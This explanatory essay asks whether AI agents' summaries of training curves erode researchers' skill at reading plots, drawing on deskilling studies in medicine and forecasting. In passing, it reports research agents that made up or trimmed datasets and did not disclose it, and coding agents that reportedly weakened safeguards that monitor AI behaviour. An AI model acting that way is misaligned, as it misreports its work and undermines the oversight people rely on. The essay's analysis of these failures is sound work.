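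ARIA can put plots into its reports, so a summary need not replace them. The quality of the reports is harder to judge. Weights & Biases tests the agent every night on about 200 tasks, and at the time of the talk a new version had passed 73% of them and the current version 72%. Chance could easily produce that gap of about two tasks. In one task, a user asks what can be learned from the difference between two good runs. One language model judges whether the answer is correct, another judges whether it is interesting, and a fixed rule checks that ARIA made no more than six tool calls. That limit favours quick answers over a long look at the curves. Sweeney told the audience that people must still review the agent's work, because language models miss some kinds of bad behaviour.

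### Numbers that hide a shape

An agent summarizing a long log has to reduce it to a few numbers and sentences, and very different data can produce the same numbers. The statistician Francis Anscombe illustrated this in *Graphs in Statistical Analysis* (1973) with four sets of eleven points, now known as Anscombe's quartet. In all four, *x* averages 9, *y* averages 7.5 and the best-fitting line is *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*. When plotted, the first set scatters loosely around a line and the second follows a smooth curve. In the third, all but one of the points lie on a straight line, and in the fourth, all but one have the same *x*.

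*Same Stats, Different Graphs* (Matejka and Fitzmaurice, 2017) describes a program that makes datasets with nearly identical summary statistics that look different when plotted. The program started from the Datasaurus, a drawing of a dinosaur made of 142 points, and nudged the points at random towards a chosen shape. It kept a nudge only if the averages, standard deviations and correlation stayed the same to two decimal places. It produced twelve more pictures, including a star and a circle, with the dinosaur's statistics.

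These examples involve only a few statistics. Adding the largest distance from the fitted line would reveal Anscombe's stray point, but someone has to think of including it before knowing the shape of the data.

The same thing can happen with a loss curve. Suppose the invented run of 10,000 steps also had a wide spike around step 6,000, where the loss climbs steadily for 100 steps to 0.6 above its trend, then comes back down over the next 100. The spike is a triangle with an area of ½ × 200 × 0.6 = 60, so it raises the average loss over the run by 60 / 10,000, or 0.006. That is no more than the standard deviation Zhao and colleagues measured between runs of a small model that differed only in their random seed. The final loss is still 2.85, which is also the lowest, and the highest is still 10.80, at step 1. Someone who read only the average, final, lowest and highest loss would not know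 the spike had happened. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, the spike would be 20 pixels across, and it would still be about 0.5 high after smoothing with a weight of 0.95.

Even a rule like the K2 reports' spike test, which compares each loss with the recent median, could miss this rise. With a 1,000-step window, the median stays close to the trend and the peak scores over 15, against a threshold of 5. With a 100-step window, the whole window lies on the slope when the loss peaks, so the median is 0.3 above the trend. The slope also inflates the rule's estimate of jitter to 0.22. Dividing the peak's distance from the median by that estimate gives a score of about 1.4, which passes as normal.

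### Looking with a question in mind

An agent can read the whole series, or plot it, and still overlook what nobody asked about, as people do. In *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), Yanai and Lercher gave 33 students an invented data set with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had walked in a day. A plot of one against the other shows a gorilla. Some students were given specific hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and could add anything else they noticed. The others were asked only what they concluded from the data.

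Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis (64%) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 who had hypotheses to test (26%). The students without a hypothesis were therefore about two and a half times as likely to find it. Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. With so few students, the real difference could be much smaller.

Most of the radiologists who missed a gorilla in a lung scan had looked straight at it. Yanai and Lercher's students could have missed the gorilla in their data by never plotting it, because testing a difference in averages or a correlation doesn't require a plot. Similarly, an agent told to "check this run for loss spikes and divergence" can do exactly that without ever producing the plot in which something else would stand out.

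A vague instruction isn't necessarily better. Felin and colleagues objected in 2021 that people need some expectation to observe anything. Biderman noticed the gap in the GPT-NeoX curve only because a well-known plot had led her to expect an early phase that wasn't there. Expectations about what a healthy run looks like seem to help, but a short list of faults to check may narrow what people look for.

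### The eye against a formal test

Plots can also mislead, and statisticians have measured how often using an experiment called a *line-up*. They fit a line to data and plot the residuals, the gaps between the data and the line, which should look like shapeless noise if the line fits well. They place this plot among 19 others drawn from simulated data in which nothing is wrong, and ask people to pick the odd one out. A person who sees no difference will pick the real plot one time in 20. If five people judge independently, the chance that at least three pick it by luck is about 0.1%.

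*Validation of Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2013) compared people's choices in line-ups with the results of standard tests on the same simulated data. Overall, people did about as well as the tests. They did better when the effect was large or when stray values in the data broke the tests' assumptions, and worse when the effect was small.

In *A Plot Is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2024), Li, Cook and colleagues collected almost 8,000 judgements of residual plots from 443 people. The standard tests often rejected fits that looked fine to people, and the researchers conclude that the tests are too sensitive. That is reasonable for a fitted line, since a flaw too faint to see rarely changes the conclusion. It applies less well to a training run, because a serious problem can start small. The slow divergence in Chen and colleagues' experiment began as a rise too small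 to notice, so a test that reacted early would have been useful.

People can also see a problem that doesn't exist. If most of the data lie at one end of the horizontal axis, the residuals there spread further up and down because there are more of them. The plot then looks like a fan, the usual sign of uneven noise, and can cause a false alarm when shown alone. In a line-up, the 19 harmless plots have the same fan shape, so people can't pick out the real one.

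The rise in gradient norm at the end of many runs can also be mistaken for a problem. In a line-up with 19 healthy runs that used the same learning-rate schedule, it would look ordinary because their gradient norms would rise too. Nobody appears to have tried line-ups with training diagnostics, but a laboratory with an archive of runs already has the data, and an agent could assemble one in moments.

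### What agents left out of their own papers

The closest evidence on agents' summaries comes from systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects and write them up. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two of these, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task so that neither system could have encountered it before. The data were sequences of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labelled each one "accept" or "reject".

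In one experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of them, so a much higher score meant that something was wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It got them by using only part of the supplied data or making up a new data set, not by looking at the test answers, and readers of the finished paper could not always tell. Agent Laboratory did the same kind of thing in two of its 20 runs. According to its logs, it did so to save time, but neither paper disclosed the change.

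Another experiment tested how each system picks the best of several candidate experiments to develop or write up. The researchers took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and picked the one with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, though less. A system that selects by test score will tend to report lucky results, as would a person who tried 20 useless changes and kept the best run.

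The accuracy measures that Agent Laboratory reported also depended on their order in the task description, which defined two equally good ones. When one came first, the system reported only that one in all 20 runs. When the other came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. A researcher comparing two such reports might wonder why one omitted a measure, though the omission had nothing to do with the experiment.

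Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault. For each fault, they tested it on 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
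| Misusing measures of accuracy | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor's hit rate across all four faults was 47.0% and its false-alarm rate was 44.3%, which gives a *d′* of 0.07. With the logs and code, the rates were 78.3% and 30.0%, which gives a *d′* of 1.3. That is slightly better than radiologists did when they saw each mammogram for half a second.

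The comparison is slightly biased against the papers. Leaks of test data and misuse of measures were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. They describe planting the leaks in the code and logs, so the papers may have contained no clue to them. The researchers intervened less to produce the other two faults, and the gain there was still 15 to 16.5 percentage points. Even with more documents, the auditor was unreliable. If only 5% of projects had a fault, a 30% false-alarm rate would mean that about one flag in eight was right.

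Both systems ran on models that are now old, and a paper about a whole project differs from a paragraph about one run. Better agents should invent fewer data sets, but a reader still can't detect an omission if the summary gives no hint of it. Asking the same agent to check its summary may offer little protection, because it could overlook the same thing twice.

Some checks are also worth keeping outside the agents' control. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report of October 2026, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Those safeguards were for monitoring agents rather than loss curves, but a simple rule that alerts an engineer when the loss passes a threshold has a similar role, and an agent with permission to edit the monitoring code could switch it off.

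### Misreading the plot

An agent might also misread a plot. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three openly available models on nearly 4,000 simple questions about scatter plots with at most 16 points. The models averaged between 55% and 69% correct. All three could count a single point, but none ever counted 16 correctly.

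The researchers traced many of the errors to information lost between the part of the model that processes the image and the part that produces text. The correct positions of the points were often present in the image part even when the answer was wrong. Two of the three models often listed coordinates first and then did arithmetic with them, so one misread point made the rest of the calculation wrong.

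Giving the models the correct coordinates helped them answer questions about one or a few points, but it generally made them worse at questions about the whole set, such as whether the points were correlated or formed clusters. A list of exact numbers apparently conveyed the overall shape less well than the picture did.

These were small models from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may be able to count to 16. For a loss curve, an agent can also read the logged values instead of the image, as the language models in Zhao and colleagues' forecasting test did. It is sensible to test an agent on plots with known answers, including questions about shape, before relying on it.

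### Four possible losses

A researcher who reads "one brief spike, recovered" instead of the plot may lose several things, some easier to get back than others.

Detail about the run itself is the easiest to recover, since the log still exists, but the reader has to know there is something to look up. The noise in the SmolLM3 team's loss curve helped them because it reminded them of an old bug. "Loss falling normally" would have been a true description of that curve, but it would not have reminded them of the bug. A summary can include a measure of noise, but only if someone thought to ask for one.

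Researchers learn what normal variation looks like from healthy runs, but those get the shortest summaries because there is nothing to report. If the findings on mammograms carry over, researchers who rarely see healthy curves will mostly make mistakes by raising false alarms. They will also be less able to question the agent, because a sentence like "the gradient norm was unusually high" means little to someone who doesn't know how much the norm usually varies. Experienced researchers learned this in earlier years, but a newcomer who has only read summaries may never learn it.

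Observations nobody asked for are harder to assess, because no one can count the discoveries people failed to make. One example from a real run is the sudden switch in the mushroom images, which the experts who used DeepTracker would probably not have thought to ask about. Agents can make unexpected observations too, and in the ARIA demonstration Sweeney asked only for "patterns". No one yet knows whether agents notice the same oddities as people. If they notice different ones, a laboratory would benefit from using both agents and people.

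Finally, a researcher who relies on summaries may lose the habit of predicting. Someone watching a run keeps making predictions, such as that a spike will be over within a few steps, and soon finds out whether they were right. A summary usually arrives after the outcome is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. A researcher who reads that a run recovered may therefore feel that they would have predicted it, and learn nothing about their own judgement.

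Prediction also seems to help people learn. Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom Demonstrations*, found that physics students who only watched a demonstration understood the ideas behind it no better than students who had not seen it, while those who predicted the outcome beforehand understood significantly more. These students had to grasp a principle rather than recognise a shape, so the result may not transfer to reading curves. But the novices who learned to read medical images had also committed to an answer before they saw the right one.

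If the agent attached the finished plot to its summary, the researcher would see the missing detail and might notice something unexpected. The researcher still couldn't practice predicting the outcome, because the plot, like the summary, shows how the run ended. To allow that practice, the agent would have to send the first fifth of the curve, wait for the researcher's forecast, and then send the rest. This would take the researcher a few seconds per run.

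### What the agent adds

These losses matter less because nobody was going to look at most of the plots anyway. If each of the 200 runs in Sweeney's project logged 50 quantities, there would be 10,000 plots, and looking at each for five seconds would take almost 14 hours. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents were working an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and that over two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. When runs are started at that rate, researchers without a summary would often not look at the plots at all.

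An agent can also check quantities that people seldom plot. In minutes, it could write a script that looks for frozen weights in every run, like those in the two filters that surprised DeepTracker's users. Schneider and colleagues' flat loss curve, which hid steady progress, would have worried fewer people if a tool had tracked the curvature of the loss surface by default. But when an agent checks more series, more of them will look odd by chance. A rule that wrongly flags one series in 1,000 would raise ten false alarms in those 10,000 plots.

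The gain in consistency is more limited. A fixed formula is more consistent than a person, but a language model doesn't follow one, as Agent Laboratory's choice of accuracy measures shows. Labs can make summaries more consistent by having the agent run the same script on every log and judge only the script's results. They could also check consistency by giving an agent the same log twice, with the quantities in a different order, and comparing the two summaries.

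Agents can also put a run in context by finding similar past runs. Such runs helped the forecaster in Zhao and colleagues' test, and they would presumably help a person reading a new curve. Finding them by hand in an archive of thousands is tedious, but an agent can do it for every run, including those that nobody suspects of having a problem.

The summary matters most when a decision depends on it. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer makes the decision, but Claude has already chosen the explanation and the evidence. If the evidence is only text, the engineer can judge little beyond whether the argument is consistent. With the plots and test results attached, they could notice, for example, that the problem began before its supposed cause.

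For the invented run with its extra spike, a more useful summary might read: "Final loss 2.85. Flat from step 5,000 to 8,000, like the last six runs with this schedule. Wide spike from step 5,900 to 6,100, peak 0.6 above trend, cause unknown; plot attached with three similar runs. Evaluation scores not checked." This is a few lines longer than the version that omitted the plateau, but from it the researcher learns where to look, what to compare the spike with, and what the agent did not check. A newcomer could still read many such summaries without learning to spot a wide spike on an unmarked plot.

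## Studies of readers who were given machine readings

Nobody appears to have tested whether researchers who rely on agents' summaries become worse at reading plots. The nearest evidence comes from medicine and weather forecasting, where people have worked with machine readings for longer. Many electrocardiographs print a suggested diagnosis next to the heart trace, and newer software marks suspicious spots on mammograms and on live video of the bowel. Weather forecasters were already arguing about computer guidance in the 1970s.

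Machine help could damage a reader's skill in three ways. An experienced reader might lose the skill for lack of practice, a newcomer who always has the machine's answer might never acquire it, and either might learn the wrong skill, such as looking for the machine's marks instead of for disease. *Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is a separate problem because it can affect someone whose skill is intact.

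### Polish clinics before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI software that highlights suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics had the software with colonoscopies done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The margin of error for this 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

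However, this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

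The later patients also included a higher proportion of men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so they could not adjust for everything.

Some of the study's secondary results make a general loss of skill less likely. Much of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they were highest initially, as would happen if those initial rates were partly luck.

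When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they found before the software arrived. If the software helps doctors find growths, the rate should have risen, unless the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more hurried. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that doctors who use AI regularly get worse without it. If so, randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who were already below their usual standard.

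### Later results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
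|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, such as age, the researchers found that these doctors kept almost none of this gain afterwards. The unadjusted results suggest they kept over half of it, but their patients in the last phase were older, and older people have more polyps.

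In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in the Polish study was 0.69. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a lasting loss of that size, but a smaller one is possible.

It is harder to say whether AI held back the less experienced doctors. They might have been expected to improve in the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases. But they may already have levelled off, as trainees in another study did after about 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much.

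Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may come from a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, examined three years of data from a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI. General improvement over the three years could have hidden a small loss, and the study excluded patients examined by novices.

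*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That evidence is enough to justify a better experiment, but not to conclude that using AI for a few months makes experienced doctors less skilled.

Even a real decline need not be bad. In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) use the term *skill reallocation* for when doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately.

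### Wrong diagnoses on heart traces

For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues gave 30 junior doctors the same 100 electrocardiograms three times, with four weeks between rounds. Half of the doctors were training in cardiology and half in other fields. In one round the doctors saw no suggested diagnosis. In another they saw a single suggestion for each electrocardiogram, which was wrong half the time, and in the last they saw four suggestions, one of them right.

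The doctors accepted almost 90% of the correct single suggestions. The cardiology trainees also accepted 31% of the wrong ones and the other doctors accepted 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. The cardiology trainees read the traces better overall, but this advantage disappeared when the suggestion was correct, so no one could have told from those cases alone which doctors knew how to read a trace.

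Doctors make the same mistake with real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom a computer had diagnosed with one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The computer was wrong about 89 of them, and doctors failed to correct it in 36 of those cases (40%), close to the rate in the experiment. Twelve of those patients received blood thinners they should not have had.

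Many doctors already distrust these machines. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, clinicians described automated readings as "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and some had learned early in their careers to ignore them. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that doctors changed about 30% of nearly 160,000 readings. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. These figures do not show how often the changes were correct.

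People who overrule a machine can end up less accurate than the machine alone. The doctors in Novotny and colleagues' experiment rejected about 11% of the correct suggestions and 64% of the wrong ones. If they did the same with a machine that was right 95% of the time, they would reject about 109 correct suggestions and 32 wrong ones out of every 1,000. Even if they replaced all 32 with the right diagnosis, they would be less accurate than the machine. At these rates, a human check helps only when the machine is right less than about 85% of the time. Doctors would probably reject fewer suggestions from a machine that was nearly always right, but then they would also miss more of its errors.

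### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Experience partly protects readers from wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms they graded correctly.

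| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As with the heart traces, the groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. With a wrong suggestion, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not include readings without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, so the suggestions may not account for the whole gap.

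A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested readers with and without a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers judged 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI's marks. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%. The readers had found many of these cancers six weeks earlier, so a lack of skill cannot explain the fall. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less intently at these images with the AI, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change probably explains only part of the fall.

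Readers did better, however, on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. They gave the all-clear 39% of the time, up from 21% when they worked alone. The AI showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them.

False marks mislead some readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

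The experienced readers in these studies presumably learned much of their skill before AI was common. Future readers with as many years of experience may be less well protected if they spend those years reading with AI suggestions.

### Answering before the machine does

In all of these experiments, the readers who had help could see the machine's suggestion while deciding. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists instead graded each mammogram alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answer. When they changed a grade, it was sometimes because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, the main reason was trust in the AI.

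Answering first therefore did not stop the trainees from deferring to the AI. But it recorded their initial judgments, so anyone reviewing the cases could see when they deferred and whether they should have. It also made them search the whole image themselves. Someone who sees the AI's suggestion first and agrees with it never finds out what they would have said, but a learner who has already answered can use the suggestion as feedback, as the novices who learned to read medical images used the correct answers.

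The benefit depends on how accurate the machine is, because a learner who gives the right answer and then sees a wrong one from the machine may learn the mistake. A biopsy result is better feedback than an AI's opinion, though it takes longer to arrive.

Novotny and colleagues found that doctors were more accurate when they had four suggested diagnoses to choose from than when they had none. The researchers argue that several suggestions prompt a reader to compare them, while a single one anchors the reader. However, the test made high scores easier to reach. The right diagnosis was always on the list, so guessing would have scored 25%, whereas a real machine might leave the right diagnosis out. Every doctor also did this round last.

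Readers seem to defer more to a computer when they have less information. *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation* notes that a doctor who checks someone else's reading is more likely to accept a computer's mistake than the doctor who reads the trace first. A possible reason is that the doctor checking the reading has no access to the patient or their history.

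None of these experiments directly compared answering first with seeing the suggestion first. The case for answering first is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between studies that also differed in their images, machines and readers. Answering first also takes longer, which matters to someone with hundreds of images to read.

### AI as a teacher

Machine readings may also help newcomers to learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the past independent work of six doctors, some of whom had learned colonoscopy with AI and some without. Those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality, but with so few doctors, a difference in talent or teaching could easily produce the same result. In Norway, less experienced doctors clearly benefited from AI only while they were using it, but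 they had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. AI may help most at the beginning, when a trainee does not yet know what a polyp looks like.

How a trainee uses the AI probably matters more than whether they have it. An AI tutor could wait for the trainee's answer, like the adaptive software for medical students, but choose the next case from a much larger archive. If a trainee misread one trace, the tutor could find ten similar ones. Polyp-marking software, by contrast, may show its mark before the trainee has noticed anything.

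In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who use such software wait for its marks instead of searching systematically. They cite an experiment in which, with AI on, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance and the doctors more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Experienced doctors could presumably go back to searching as they did before, but trainees might never learn to search systematically.

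Trainees could also learn to miss what the software misses. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that the software's benefits are smaller or less consistent for sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. A trainee who learned to recognize polyps from the software's marks might come to overlook these lesions too, though nobody has yet shown that this happens. A test that counted only adenomas would not reveal the problem, because the trainee could still score well on it.

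### Weather forecasters and computer guidance

Meteorologists have had a similar argument for half a century. In 1977 Len Snellman, who headed scientific services for the western region of the US National Weather Service, used the term "meteorological cancer" for the slow spread of a practice in which forecasters accepted the computer's forecast and put it into words. He warned that they were becoming communicators instead of meteorologists.

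Computer forecasts improved, and by 2018 human forecasters on average could not beat the best automatic systems, which correct the output of weather models for known errors. For example, if a model is usually too warm in one town at one time of day, the system lowers the predicted temperature for that town and hour.

Purcell reports that, by a Canadian forecasting centre's informal reckoning, its meteorologists were usually wrong when they altered an automated forecast or contradicted it in a broadcast. Purcell calls this evidence purely anecdotal, and people may remember the failures best. A fair test is hard to design because its result depends on the season. In autumn, low cloud and frequent rain or snow make automated forecasts for the Canadian Prairies especially poor, so a meteorologist has more room to improve on them.

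These comparisons do not show that Snellman was right about forecasters losing skill. Suppose a forecaster's temperatures are off by 3 degrees on average and the computer's by 4. Using the forecaster's temperatures instead of the computer's reduces the error. If better models cut the computer's error to 2 degrees, the same substitution increases the error, even though the forecaster is as good as ever. To detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare forecasts that people made without guidance in different decades, and forecasters who always have guidance rarely make such forecasts.

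Some meteorologists recommend analysing weather charts by hand to maintain the skill. The forecaster draws lines of equal pressure or temperature through the latest observations, and has to notice where the weather departs from what the model predicted. Supporters argue that forecasters who can diagnose the weather themselves add the most to a forecast when dangerous weather is near. This is plausible, because corrections based on past errors are least likely to work for unusual storms. But the evidence for hand analysis is mostly professional experience. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned forecasters to draw charts and then checked whether their forecasts improved.

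### Readers who see no image

The doctors in these studies could look at the image or trace themselves, even when they had a machine's reading. A researcher who receives only an agent's summary sees no plot, a more extreme condition than any the medical experiments tested.

Junior doctors accepted about a third of the wrong diagnoses even though they could check them against the trace. Someone with only a summary can't do that, so automation bias should be stronger with summaries.

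Experience may also protect researchers less than it protected radiologists, who could apply their skill to the mammogram itself. Long experience with loss curves is little help in judging the sentence "loss fell normally". It might help a researcher decide when to open the plot, but the medical studies did not test this.

The Nottingham result on missed cancers probably applies well to training diagnostics. Readers became less likely to find a cancer when the AI had not marked it, and an agent's summary that ends "no problems found" is likely to reassure researchers in the same way. The faults an agent misses may then do more harm than its false alarms, because a false alarm gives the researcher a reason to open the plot.

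The studies that found no loss of skill are less relevant to people who stop looking altogether, because the Norwegian and Japanese doctors kept inspecting the bowel themselves. Novices who took a break after learning to read medical images may be a better comparison. Their sense of a mammogram's gist faded within days, but medical students could still recognise diseased tissue weeks later. Skills that took years to build probably fade more slowly than either of these.

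The main risk for newcomers is still that they never learn the skill, and their results may not show it. When the computer was right, the less skilled doctors read heart traces as well as the cardiology trainees did. A newcomer with a reliable agent could likewise seem as good as an expert until the agent made a mistake.

Attaching plots to the summaries would give newcomers something to learn from, but they could then learn the agent's errors. If an agent regularly called slow divergences "plateaus", a newcomer would learn to see them as plateaus.

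As agents improve, researchers may end up in the forecasters' position. On routine runs, an agent could become so reliable that overruling it usually makes things worse, even when the researcher reads plots as well as ever. It would then make sense to leave those runs to the agent. But to find out whether its staff could still read a plot, a laboratory would have to ask for their judgement of some runs before showing them the agent's.
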